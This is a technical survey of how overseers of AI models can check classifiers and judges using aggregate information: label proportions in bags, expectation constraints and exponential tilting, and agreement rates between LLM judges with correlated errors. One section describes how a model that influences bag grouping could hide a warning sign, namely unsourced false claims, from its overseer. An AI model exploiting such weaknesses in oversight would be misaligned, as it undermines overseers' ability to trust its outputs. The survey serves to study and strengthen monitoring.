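An overseer can check a trained classifier against known totals, but needs to know whether accurate totals imply accurate labels for individual cases. Yu and colleagues first proved that the number of bags (groups of cases) needed to predict the label proportions of new bags grows only with the logarithm of the bag size. They then asked what accurate proportions imply for individual labels.

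Their most general result assumes nothing about how the bags were formed. If at most a share *η* of a bag has the minority label, and the classifier's proportion is within *ε* of the true one, then at least 1 − 2*η* − *ε* of its labels for that bag are right. If 5% of the claims in a bag are false and the classifier matches that proportion exactly, at least 90% of its labels are right. If 30% are false, the guarantee drops to 40%, which is the accuracy of a checker that flags the right number of claims, all of them true. If half the claims in every bag are false, a classifier can match every proportion and still get every label wrong.

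Random bags support a stronger conclusion because a classifier has to match totals in new bags as well as the ones used for training. The perverse checker's mistakes cancel out in a fixed batch, where each flag on a true claim offsets a missed false one, but in new random bags they cancel only by chance. By Yu and colleagues' formula, that checker would match the total exactly in about 7% of random bags of 50. A classifier that has the right overall rate and matches the total exactly in 90% of those bags can mislabel only about 0.2% of claims.

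This assurance weakens quickly when the overseer accepts totals that are slightly off. If the classifier has to come within two of the total in 90% of bags of 50, its error rate could be close to 5%. In bags of 1,000, the same 4% tolerance allows the total to be off by 40 claims, and the perverse checker would pass about 90% of the time despite misjudging 60% of claims.

*PAC Learning Linear Thresholds from Label Proportions* (2023) analyses bags that contain a fixed number of randomly drawn cases from each class. If the classes are unequal in size, a classifier that reverses nearly every label gets nearly every total wrong, since a bag with three false claims in ten appears to have seven. If the classes are equal in size, the reversed classifier matches the totals, so a learner who fits them may learn nearly the opposite of the true labels. Checking a few individual cases would then be enough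 to tell which classifier is correct.

### Finding a classifier that fits

The rates above describe how much data a learner needs if it can search through the candidates. That search can be impractical even when the data are perfect.

A linear classifier adds up weighted features and flags a case if the sum exceeds a threshold. If some linear classifier fits a set of individual labels perfectly, linear programming finds one efficiently. *Learnability of Linear Thresholds from Label Proportions* (Saket, 2021) showed that this is no longer true when only the label proportions in bags of two are known. Suppose each bag contains one true and one false claim, and some linear classifier splits every pair correctly. Finding a linear classifier that splits noticeably more than half of the pairs is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. The proportions don't show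 which claim in each pair is false, and a choice that suits one pair may rule out the choices that suit others.

Saket also gave an efficient algorithm guaranteed to satisfy, on average, at least two-fifths of the bags in any such collection, where each bag holds one or two cases. Satisfying a bag means matching its total exactly. A year later, Saket's *Algorithms and Hardness for Learning Linear Thresholds from Label Proportions* extended the hardness result to larger bags. For bags of up to *q* cases, satisfying much more than 1/*q* of them is NP-hard, even if a perfect linear classifier exists. For bags of up to three, his new algorithm is guaranteed to satisfy only one-twelfth of them.

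In *Hardness of Learning Boolean Functions from Label Proportions*, Guruswami and Saket (2024) found worse results for an even simpler kind of rule, which flags a case if it has any of several listed features. Such a rule is easy to learn from individual labels. But with bags of at most two cases, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies even 1% of the bags when one exists that satisfies all of them. Saket's algorithm is still guaranteed to find a linear classifier that satisfies at least two-fifths of the bags.

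These hardness results are for the worst case. The proofs construct bags that encode a hard problem, and randomly formed bags of real data may not resemble them. On simulated data, Saket's algorithm for bags of three often labelled new cases accurately. The hardness results matter most to an overseer who cannot influence how the bags are formed.

### How well the methods work on images and blood cells

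Ma and colleagues compared a new method with ten existing ones on three sets of images. They used bags of 16, 32, 64 and 128 images and formed them in three ways. Random bags come from shuffling the images. Cluster bags tend to group images with similar features. For "α-first" bags, they drew the class proportions first and then picked images to match.

Their new method extends proportion matching to higher moments by also matching the share of pairs, triples and larger sets with each combination of classes. In a bag of ten claims with three false ones, 6 of the 90 ordered pairs (6.7%) consist of two false claims. A classifier that is certain that three claims are false and the other seven true also predicts 6.7%, while one that gives every claim a 30% probability of being false predicts 9%. Both predict the correct 30% share of false claims, so telling them apart in this bag requires matching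 pairs or larger sets.

The higher moments provide a stricter test of the classifier across many bags, though they add no new data because they all follow from the same proportions. They cannot show which claims in a bag are false, since swapping the classifier's predictions for two claims in the same bag changes none of the moments. Ma and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, including more moments can only narrow the set of best-fitting classifiers and never excludes the correct one.

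On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the new method labelled 94% of test images correctly with random bags of 16, 84% with bags of 64 and 67% with bags of 128. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell from 72% with bags of 16 to 24% with bags of 128.

The way the bags were formed mattered as much as their size. For CIFAR-100 with bags of 128, accuracy was 46% with cluster bags, 24% with random bags and 7% with α-first bags. The two-bag example suggests why. Each α-first bag is meant to contain about 1% of each class, give or take 0.3 percentage points, while the shares in random bags vary by about 0.9 points by chance. If α-first bags match their targets closely, they are too alike for the learner to learn much from them. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. With bags of 64, the α-first targets vary less than the shares in random bags, and accuracy is lower with α-first bags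 (77% against 84%). With bags of 128, the targets vary slightly more, and accuracy is higher (71% against 67%).

Ma and colleagues also used blood cells of 13 types, with one bag for each patient wherever the patient was known. The training data had 245 bags with an average of 105 cells. Matching moments up to the third order gave 92% accuracy, and going up to the eighth raised it only to 94%. Macro-F1, which averages the scores for each cell type and weights rare and common types equally, rose much more, from 52% to 70%. A rival method had slightly higher accuracy than either version but a macro-F1 of only 56%. An overseer looking for rare, dangerous outputs should care more about macro-F1, because a classifier can miss most of a rare class and still have high accuracy.

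Methods with strong guarantees did not always perform well. EasyLLP reached 33% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random bags of 16 and about 11% with cluster bags, where guessing would give 10%. The newer estimator from *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* reached 45% and 11%. Both losses went far below zero during training, and with cluster bags each classifier ended up predicting a single class for every image. Cluster bags also violate the assumption of random grouping behind both guarantees. DSQ, which uses squared loss and also has guarantees, reached 94% with either kind of bag, so the poor results seem to come from how the unbiased losses behave during training. Busa-Fekete and colleagues had found EasyLLP competitive in their own tests, which used two classes at a time.

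The accuracy figures are probably too high for all the methods. For each run on the image sets, Ma and colleagues reported the highest test accuracy at any point in training, and for the blood cells they chose the version of the classifier with the highest macro-F1 on the test data. The EasyLLP figures are also the best test accuracies across training rounds. An overseer with only proportions could not choose this way, because it requires individual labels. Such an overseer could use the method of Yu and colleagues, who chose the settings for their census classifier by its error on bag proportions.

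### If the model influences the bags

An overseer may have to accept bags that the overseen model helped to form. If each bag is a conversation or a day of an agent's work, the model's behaviour partly determines which outputs are grouped together. None of the experiments above tested this directly, and none used bags arranged to defeat the learner. The closest evidence is the drop from 46% to 7% on CIFAR-100, which came from grouping the same images differently.

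The way claims are grouped can hide a useful warning sign. Across the two bags of 500 claims, 396 of the 550 false claims and 99 of the 450 true claims cite no source. Moving claims between the bags could leave the first with 247 unsourced false claims and no unsourced true ones, and the second with the remaining 149 and 99, while keeping the bags 80% and 30% false. The unsourced share would then be 49.4% in the first bag and 49.6% in the second, and solving the two equations would give estimates that about 49% of false claims and 50% of true ones cite no source. The overseer would stop treating a missing source as a warning sign, although no claim, label or proportion of false claims had changed.

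A model could also hamper the overseer if its errors are spread evenly, because large bags then all have nearly the same proportion of errors and offer little contrast. This requires no rearranging or intent to deceive, since a model that is equally unreliable in every session produces such bags.

The guarantee based on the minority share holds for any grouping, because it needs only accurate totals. The losses are unbiased, and the rates of learning hold, only when bags are formed independently of their content.

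The overseer could restore that independence by waiting until the outputs are fixed and then shuffling them into new bags. This requires whoever holds the answers to count the false claims in groups the overseer chooses. An overseer with that much access could instead ask for totals over overlapping groups rather than separate bags, and with enough of these totals could work out the labels directly.

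## How are known averages built into training?

Learning from label proportions relies on many bags, each with its own total, but an overseer may have only a handful of averages, such as the overall rate of false claims or the rate among claims about drugs, along with a few labelled cases. Around 2010, researchers in natural language processing published three related methods for training a model on such averages. One of them, generalized expectation criteria, is the technique Amodei and colleagues pointed to in their 2016 agenda.

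### Three methods

Generalized expectation criteria add a penalty to training that grows with the distance between the model's average over a set of unlabelled cases and the average the overseer says it should have. *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data* (Mann and McCallum, 2010) tests a version in which the averages are label proportions and the distance is KL divergence. An overseer who knows that 30% of claims are false would enter 30% false and 70% true, and training would balance the penalty against accuracy on the labelled claims.

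Training a classifier to match a single known proportion can change which features it relies on, as well as how often it flags claims. Suppose the labelled claims show that miracle cures are usually false, but the classifier flags only 10% of the unlabelled claims. The penalty pushes that share up, most easily by flagging claims that already look slightly suspicious. If many of them also contain exclamation marks, the classifier starts to treat exclamation marks as a warning sign. Mann and McCallum cite evidence of this effect from earlier experiments they ran with a colleague, in which accuracy was significantly worse when the averages could adjust only the features that those averages described.

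The penalty has the same loophole as proportion matching on a single bag. A classifier can meet the target by using the stated proportions as its label probabilities for every case, such as 50%, 35% and 15% for three labels. Every case then gets the same label. To prevent this, Mann and McCallum sharpen the predictions before averaging them. In their tests with three or more labels, this amounts to raising each probability to the tenth power and rescaling. The classifier in the example then counts as predicting the first label 97% of the time, far from the stated 50%. They did not sharpen predictions for problems with only two labels.

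In *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010), the overseer supplies a list of feature functions and a limit on the average of each. The main example is a program that tags each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on, where the expected number of verbs in each sentence must be at least one. Posterior regularization takes the distributions over taggings that meet the limits, finds the one closest to the model's own, and trains the model towards it.

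*Learning From Measurements in Exponential Families* (Liang, Jordan and Klein, 2009) treats an average as a noisy measurement of labels that no one has seen. Its task is to label each word of a housing advertisement by the kind of information it gives, and one possible measurement is that "bedroom" describes size at least 90% of the time. A label for a single case also counts as a measurement, so the overseer can combine labels and averages, stating how inaccurate each may be. Some measurements come from real counts and others are only the overseer's beliefs, but the mathematics treats both the same way, so a confident guess has as much influence as a real count.

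In its exact form, learning from measurements is stricter than the other two methods. Suppose three of ten claims are false. A checker that gives every claim a 30% probability of being false satisfies the other two methods, but its probabilities imply only a 27% chance that exactly three are false. The exact form therefore gives a better score to a checker that is certain which three claims are false, even if it picks the wrong three. Calculating the probability of an exact total is usually impractical, so Liang and colleagues compare expected totals instead. Ganchev and colleagues show that this gives the same objective as posterior regularization.

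Generalized expectation criteria act directly on the model's own averages, without an intermediate distribution. This makes training slower, because it requires computing how every constrained feature varies with every feature the model uses. Liang and colleagues also object that the method handles overlapping information poorly. For example, if an overseer enters the same average twice, its penalty doubles, whereas repeating an exact constraint in posterior regularization changes nothing.

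### Finding the closest distribution

Let *p*(*y*) be the model's probability for an output *y*, *f*(*y*) a feature function and *b* the lowest acceptable average. The constraint set *Q* contains every distribution *q* under which E[*f*] is at least *b*. Ganchev and colleagues use *y* for a hidden labelling, such as the tags for all the words in a text, but the algebra is the same if *y* is a language model's response.

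Posterior regularization projects the model onto *Q*, which means choosing the member of *Q* with the smallest KL divergence from *p*:

KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*y*) log(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)).

To solve this, attach a multiplier *λ* to the required average and another, *γ*, to the requirement that probabilities sum to one. The quantity to minimise becomes

Σ *q*(*y*) log(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)) − *λ*(Σ *q*(*y*)*f*(*y*) − *b*) + *γ*(Σ *q*(*y*) − 1).

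At the minimum, a small change in any *q*(*y*) makes no difference, so the derivative for each output is zero:

log(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)) + 1 − *λf*(*y*) + *γ* = 0.

Rearranging gives *q*(*y*) as *p*(*y*) times e^(*λf*(*y*)) times a constant that is the same for every output. Since the probabilities must sum to one,

*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) e^(*λf*(*y*)) / *Z*(*λ*), where *Z*(*λ*) = Σ *p*(*y*) e^(*λf*(*y*)).

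This is exponential tilting. The only unknown is *λ*, and substituting the solution back gives the dual problem of choosing *λ* ≥ 0 to maximise *λb* − log *Z*(*λ*). The slope of that expression is *b* minus the tilted average, so it is zero where the average equals *b*. If the model already meets the limit, *λ* is zero and the model doesn't change.

The dual problem has one unknown for each average, while the original problem has one for each possible output. With 17 tags, a 20-word sentence has about 4 × 10²⁴ possible taggings.

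Suppose 40% of a model's claims cite a source, and the overseer requires at least 80%. Let *f* be 1 for a sourced claim and 0 otherwise, and let *w* = e^*λ*, the factor that multiplies the probability of every sourced claim. The tilted average is 0.4*w* / (0.4*w* + 0.6). Setting this to 0.8 gives *w* = 6, so *λ* ≈ 1.79 and *Z* = 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 = 3.

| Kind of claim | Before | Multiplied by | Product | After dividing by 3 |
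|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced, true | 30% | 6 | 1.8 | 60% |
| Sourced, false | 10% | 6 | 0.6 | 20% |
| Unsourced, true | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | 10% |
| Unsourced, false | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | 10% |

The overall share of false claims falls from 40% to 30%, because sourced claims were already more reliable. But false claims that cite a source double from 10% of the output to 20%, and readers may be most likely to believe these.

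An overseer would prefer a model whose sourced claims were all true, with shares of 80%, 0%, 10% and 10%. That distribution also meets the requirement, but its KL divergence from the original model is 0.56, compared with 0.33 for the tilted one, so the projection yields the tilted one. Khalifa and colleagues, who apply the same result to language models, include a theorem that the closest distribution is unique, so there are never equally close distributions from which an overseer could pick the more truthful.

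### Projecting and refitting

The model still has to learn the tilted distribution. Ganchev and colleagues project the current model onto the constraint set, then refit the model's parameters as if the tilted distribution's labels were training data. They repeat both steps until the model stops changing. The overall objective is how well the model explains the text minus its distance from the constraint set. No round can lower this objective, but the process can settle on a solution that is not the best one.

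Each feature must be a sum over small parts of the output to keep the calculation manageable. The number of verbs in a sentence is such a sum, so tilting multiplies the probability of each verb tag separately and the original tagging algorithm still works. Whether a sentence contains at least one verb depends on the whole sentence, so Ganchev and colleagues instead require the average number of verbs to be at least one. A tagger that gives a sentence two verbs with probability one half, and none otherwise, meets this requirement even though it finds no verb half the time.

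The final model may not meet the constraint. *Prediction-Constrained Training for Semi-Supervised Mixture and Topic Models* (2017) criticises posterior regularization because it constrains the auxiliary distribution *q*, which can end up far from the model's own predictions. Ganchev and colleagues acknowledge that the model must be flexible enough to learn the target, and that even then it may violate the constraint on new data. One remedy is to project again whenever the model is used. This always improved their results when matching words between English and French sentences, but it was not possible for their parser, because the constraint depended on English translations that would not be available in use.

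### What tilting cannot correct

Training applies the required average by giving each output *y* a score, *λf*(*y*), where *f*(*y*) is the feature being averaged. An overseer doesn't need to know which outputs are wrong, but a program must be able to calculate the feature for every output.

An overseer who knows that 30% of claims are false can impose that rate on a checker, because a program can read the feature "the checker labels this claim false" from the checker's verdict. For a model that writes claims, the corresponding feature would be "this claim is false", which no one can calculate without judging the claim. The overseer has to use a substitute, such as a missing source or a flag from a checker, and the method then controls the average of that substitute.

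Two outputs with the same feature value get the same multiplier, so their relative probabilities stay the same. In the worked example, one in four sourced claims is false both before and after tilting. Even if the overseer set a stricter target that required a source for every claim, a quarter of the claims would still be false. Only a feature that separates true sourced claims from false ones, such as a program that checks whether the source exists, could lower that share.

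The original model also determines which cases change most. Suppose a model refuses three requests with probabilities of 50%, 20% and about 6%, and the overseer requires an average of 50%. If refusal is the only feature, tilting multiplies the odds of refusing each request by the same factor. A factor of 4 raises the probabilities to 80%, 50% and 20%, which average 50%.

The constraint helps if the request at the top of that list is dangerous. But that request might be a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer program, and the one at the bottom might be a dangerous request in innocent wording. The model would then refuse the harmless request 80% of the time and answer the dangerous one 80% of the time. If a model initially refuses every request with 2% probability, imposing a 5% rate raises the probability to 5% for every request, so the model refuses at random.

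Refitting can improve on this if the model's early guesses are mostly right, since the model then learns from the content of the cases it has moved. But refitting can also entrench a mistake. Ganchev and colleagues required an English-to-French word-matching model and a French-to-English one to agree. In one sentence pair, the English word "internal" had no French counterpart and should have been left unmatched, but both models matched it to "le", which satisfied the constraint.

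### How much did the averages help?

Ganchev and colleagues trained a parser to work out which word each word in a Bulgarian or Spanish sentence depends on. They ran a good English parser on translations of the sentences, then used automatic word matching to transfer the links between words back to the original language. Some of the transferred links were wrong, so they required the parser to keep only 90% of them in each sentence on average, which let it drop those that fitted badly.

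With 10,000 training sentences, one type of parser trained with the aggregate constraint found the correct parent for 66.9% of Bulgarian words and 70.6% of Spanish words. A baseline that added the links suggested by English in random order wherever they fitted, then filled the gaps at random, reached 63.8% and 67.6%. For a second type of parser, the gain over the baseline was 1.3 percentage points in each language. Without any links from English, this parser had reached at most 55.4% and 41.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the links suggested for individual words, and treating them as an aggregate added a little more by tolerating errors.

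The tagging experiments show more clearly that an aggregate can look right while the individual labels are poor. Ganchev and colleagues trained taggers without labelled text, relying on the fact that most words take only a few tags. "Run", for example, can be a noun or a verb but never an adverb. They measured how many different tags each word received across a whole collection, on a scale where 1 means a word always gets the same tag. A tagger trained on correct labels scored 1.23 on *Wall Street Journal* text.

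Posterior regularization brought its taggers close to that level, and their output carried more information about the true tags than that of two rival methods on all three collections tested. One rival, a Bayesian method, often used even fewer tags per word, but its output was often less informative than that of a tagger with no constraint. An overseer who looked only at the number of tags per word would have had no reason to reject the Bayesian method.

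Averages that depend on visible content give the overseer more control. In work on labelled features, a person states which label usually goes with a particular word, and training uses that rate as a constraint. Mann and McCallum cite user experiments in which labelling features produced better classifiers than spending the same time labelling cases.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on the housing advertisements, using 1,000 unlabelled ads and the usual label for each of 33 words. Adding these to 10 labelled ads raised accuracy from 67.7% to 71.4%, and adding them to 100 raised it from 81.5% to 82.5%. An earlier system based on generalized expectation criteria did better with 10 labelled ads (74.6%) and worse with 100 (80.5%). However, the rates for the 33 words came from all 100 labelled ads, so the 10-ad result relied on more than 10 labelled ads.

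Most early uses of posterior regularization constrained each case separately. *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* (2012) instead matched averages across a whole dataset, allowing small deviations, and found this very helpful when labels were scarce.

Liang and colleagues also addressed which average an overseer should ask for next. Their framework estimates how much each possible measurement would improve predictions and subtracts its cost. The full calculation was slow, so for tagging they used the shortcut of asking about the words whose tags were most uncertain under the current model. This worked better than choosing words at random. Asking about the most frequent words worked worse than random, probably because those words were too alike. The shortcut's weakness for oversight is that it is unlikely to select words the model tags confidently but wrongly.

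### When the stated average is wrong

Mann and McCallum deliberately gave the wrong class proportions to a classifier that identified names in news text. The largest of the nine classes made up 84% of cases. Accuracy barely changed when they stated this share as 80%, and fell only slightly when they stated it as 61%. It had levelled off by the time the stated proportions were nearly equal, at about 11% each.

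This is reassuring only about errors that move the proportions towards equality. These errors never made the stated share of the largest class smaller than the others, and labelled examples also guided the classifier. In a projection with two labels, a wrong target multiplies every case's odds by the same wrong factor, so the cases stay in the same order of suspicion. This would matter little to an overseer who uses the checker to decide which claims to read first, but it could change many of the verdicts that another overseer relies on.

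A more realistic source of error is estimating a proportion from a small sample. Mann and McCallum tested this on housing advertisements and on citations from computer science papers, where the task was to label each word by its role. The table shows the percentage of words labelled correctly.

| Labelled examples | Labels only | With proportions estimated from those examples | With accurate proportions |
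|---|---|---|---|
| 1 advertisement | 41.2 | 41.3 | 45.7 |
| 10 advertisements | 55.9 | 57.5 | 63.0 |
| 100 advertisements | 75.8 | 77.4 | 77.1 |
| 1 citation | 24.9 | 25.5 | 37.3 |
| 10 citations | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |
| 100 citations | 72.7 | 72.4 | 72.0 |

Accurate proportions helped most when labels were scarcest, which is also when an overseer is least able to estimate them. Someone with one labelled citation would gain 12 percentage points from the true proportions but almost nothing from a guess based on that citation. With 100 labelled citations, even the true proportions no longer helped. In the news task, proportions estimated from 1,000 labelled cases were about as good as the true ones, but an overseer with that many labels could also train on them directly.

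Allowing some slack limits the damage from a bad figure. In one version of posterior regularization, the overseer sets a penalty for missing the target instead of enforcing it exactly. With a single average, *λ* cannot exceed that penalty. If the penalty is 1 in the example of sourced claims, the multiplier cannot exceed e, about 2.7, and the share of sourced claims stops at 64% instead of reaching 80%. Liang and colleagues instead accept any average within a stated margin of the measurement. With either method, the overseer has to decide how far to trust the figure before seeing its effects.

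### The same formula in reinforcement learning

Developers of language models already use exponential tilting, usually without a target average. After a model has learned to predict text, they train it further to earn a reward, a score for each response that may come from human ratings, a trained model or an automatic check. *GVPO++* (2026) gives the objective they commonly use:

average reward − *β* × KL(model ‖ reference model).

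The penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the reference model. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) gives the solution, in slightly different notation, as the reference model's probability for each response multiplied by e^(reward/*β*), then rescaled. This is the projection formula with the reward as the feature and 1/*β* in place of *λ*.

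*Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) had worked out the correspondence with reinforcement learning in full. The constraint corresponds to the reward, and the model before projection corresponds to the old policy, where a policy is the system that chooses actions. In some reinforcement learning algorithms, the policy update is also equivalent to the refitting step.

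In posterior regularization, the overseer chooses the average and solving the dual problem gives the multiplier, whereas in reinforcement learning the developer chooses *β*, which determines the average. With a reward of 1 for each sourced claim, a *β* of 0.56 would produce the 80% rate, a *β* of 1 would produce 64%, and a *β* of 0.1 would make almost every claim sourced. For a goal such as "half of the biographies are of women", a developer would have to find the right *β* or use a method that targets the rate directly.

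Repeated training widens this difference. If the developer keeps *β* at 1 but replaces the reference model with the newly trained one after each round, the share of sourced claims rises from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. If the developer instead requires an average of 80%, the multiplier falls to zero once the model meets it, and the tilting stops.

Hu and colleagues used the connection to learn part of the constraint from data, which is useful when no one can write the feature down exactly. They adjusted the feature so that real examples become more likely under the tilted distribution. They warned against adjusting it so that the model's current outputs score highly, because those outputs may be poor. An overseer who trains a checker to supply the feature faces the same choice, and a checker that learns to approve whatever the model produces would make the average look better without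 improving any output.

Recent work with language models uses parts of posterior regularization. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025) has a model generate thousands of principles for improving its own answers, and uses posterior regularization to justify reducing them to a short list. The constraint sets the average use of every principle outside the list to zero. This is a pointwise constraint in practice, because an average of zero means that no answer can use those principles. The method also skips the projection. Instead, it groups similar principles and keeps one from each group, on the grounds that this works equally well in practice.

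*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) is closer to what someone overseeing aggregates would want. It multiplies a language model's probability for each response by a factor based on the response's estimated risk, and it adjusts a threshold to hold overall risk at a target level. The target is an aggregate, but the method applies it through a risk score for each response. If two responses to the same prompt get the same risk estimate, the adjustment leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, even if one is far more dangerous.

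## Can agreement rates between imperfect judges replace checked answers?

An overseer who relies on a judge to check claims needs to know how accurate the judge is, and the usual test is to compare its verdicts with answers that someone has already checked. If nobody can check the claims, the overseer can give them to several judges and record how often each pair agrees. These agreement rates are aggregates that the overseer can compute without knowing the correct answers, and under strong assumptions they determine each judge's accuracy exactly. The most important assumption, that the judges make their mistakes independently, is false for language models.

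### From medical records to labelling functions

Weak supervision means training a model on labels from several unreliable sources instead of labels known to be correct. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene described an early version for medical records in which clinicians give different answers to the same question about a patient and no one knows the right one. Their method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority answer for each patient. It uses that guess to estimate how often each clinician makes each kind of mistake, then uses those error rates to weight the clinicians' answers and improve the guess. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

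*Data Programming* (2016) applied the idea to labels produced by programs. Users write rules called labelling functions, which are much like the rules in DeepDive, which Amodei and colleagues cited for its noisy hints. For example, an analyst looking for television interviews with Bernie Sanders might combine a face detector with a search for his name in the captions. Either rule can give a wrong label or no label.

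*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) presents a system that estimates how far to trust each labelling rule, then trains a model on the combined labels. In a user study, experts built models 2.8 times faster with it than by hand labelling, and the models performed 45.5% better on average than those trained on seven hours of hand labelling. In other tests, its models came within 3.6% on average of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled datasets.

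### Three judges and three equations

Early methods found the judges' accuracies by repeated approximation. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fast and Three-rious* that three judges are enough to solve for them directly.

Let *y* be +1 if a claim is true and −1 if it is false, and let *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ be the judges' verdicts on the same scale. The product *v*₁*y* is +1 when judge 1 is right and −1 when wrong. Its average, *a*₁, is therefore judge 1's accuracy minus their error rate, which is 0.8 if they are right 90% of the time.

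The overseer cannot observe *y*, but can observe *v*₁*v*₂, which is +1 when two judges agree and −1 when they disagree. Since *y*² is always 1,

*v*₁*v*₂ = (*v*₁*y*)(*v*₂*y*).

If knowing that judge 1 is right says nothing about whether judge 2 is right, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

E[*v*₁*v*₂] = *a*₁*a*₂.

For example, three judges who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time have *a*₁ = 0.8, *a*₂ = 0.6 and *a*₃ = 0.4.

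| Pair of judges | Agreement moment | Share of claims on which they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 74% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 66% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 62% |

An overseer who knows only the moments can work backwards. Multiplying the two that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third leaves

*a*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

so *a*₁ = 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the others. Two judges would not be enough, because a single moment of 0.48 also fits a pair who are each right about 85% of the time. With more than three judges, Fu and colleagues solve many trios and take the mean or median for each judge.

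We can then use the judges' accuracies to estimate how likely an individual claim is to be true. Suppose half of all claims are true. If all three judges call a claim true, the probability that it is true is about 99%. If judge 1 calls it true and the other two call it false, the probability is about 49%, so following the majority here would be little better than tossing a coin.

### Three assumptions

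The calculation assumes conditional independence, which means that once the true answer is known, one judge's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. This assumption fails if both judges learned the same myth, or if some claims are harder than others for everyone.

Each judge must also be equally accurate on true and false claims. If 70% of claims are true and three judges call every claim true, they always agree. All three moments are 1, so the method estimates that the judges are always right, although they are wrong about the 30% of claims that are false. These judges are conditionally independent, since their verdicts never vary. Dawid and Skene's model allows a different error rate for each true answer. With three judges, it has seven unknowns: two error rates for each judge and the share of true claims. The eight possible combinations of verdicts supply seven independent frequencies.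 But the model still requires conditional independence and cannot assess judges who give the same verdict on every claim.

Finally, the judges must be better than chance on average. Judges who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time produce the same three moments as the judges in the table, because reversing every verdict does not change who agrees with whom. The overseer has to rule out the reversed solution on other grounds.

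### When two judges share errors

Now let judges 1 and 2 share some of their errors, perhaps because they are versions of the same model. Their accuracies are still 90% and 80%, but they are wrong together on 6.5% of claims instead of the 2% that independence would give. They now agree on 83% of claims, and their moment rises from 0.48 to 0.66. Judge 3 still errs independently, so the other moments stay the same. The method then gives

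*a*₁² = 0.66 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.88,

which implies that judge 1 is right about 97% of the time. It puts judges 2 and 3 at about 85% and 67%. The two judges with shared errors look better than they are, and the independent judge looks worse.

The overseer sees no sign of a problem, because three independent judges with accuracies of 97%, 85% and 67% would produce exactly these moments. If half the claims are true, each combination of verdicts is also as common in one trio as in the other, so collecting more verdicts would not distinguish them. Both trios are unanimous on 55.5% of claims. The method's estimates imply that about 0.3% of those unanimous verdicts are wrong, but the true figure is 3.5%.

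If true and false claims are not equally common, the overseer can also use the proportion of claims that each judge calls true. A mismatch in these proportions could mean that the judges have shared errors, or that one judge is better at recognising true claims than false ones.

A fourth judge makes it possible to test whether the judges err independently. Suppose this judge is right 75% of the time and errs independently of the others, which gives moments of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 with judges 1, 2 and 3. If all four were independent, multiplying the moment for judges 1 and 2 by the moment for judges 3 and 4 would give the same result as pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Instead the products are 0.132 and 0.096, so some judges must share errors. But the six moments don't show which ones, because they fit equally well if judges 1 and 2 are independent and very accurate while judges 3 and 4 share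 errors.

Even this test fails if all the judges rely on the same popular belief. Suppose the belief is right about 90% of claims, and the judges reproduce it 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with independent slips. Every moment then fits the method's assumptions exactly, and adding judges of the same kind would not expose the problem. The method reports accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, which are the rates at which the judges match the belief. Their actual accuracies are 82%, 74% and 66%.

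### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

The largest comparison is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

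Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion about capable models. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the rest. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because errors they shared with it were counted as correct.

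Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such errors do to a panel. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority verdict of 100 people. To express the overlap, Kohli used a formula for the number of independent votes a panel is worth,

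*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time instead of about 0.02%. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%.

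People disagree on many of these items too, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. That explains only part of the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. On a separate task of choosing the better of two responses, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and was worth two votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

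The two judges who shared errors in the worked example had an error correlation of 0.375, which is no higher than is typical for a pair on Kohli's panel. If all three pairs in that example had a correlation of 0.39, the three-judge method would estimate the judges' accuracies at about 91%, 91% and 82% instead of the true 90%, 80% and 70%. Kohli tested Dawid and Skene's method on the panel's verdicts. It did slightly worse than a majority vote on the sentence task (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on a related task with two possible answers (89.5% against 88.7%).

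*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a legal benchmark, outside general reasoning tests. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the votes alone did not show which one.

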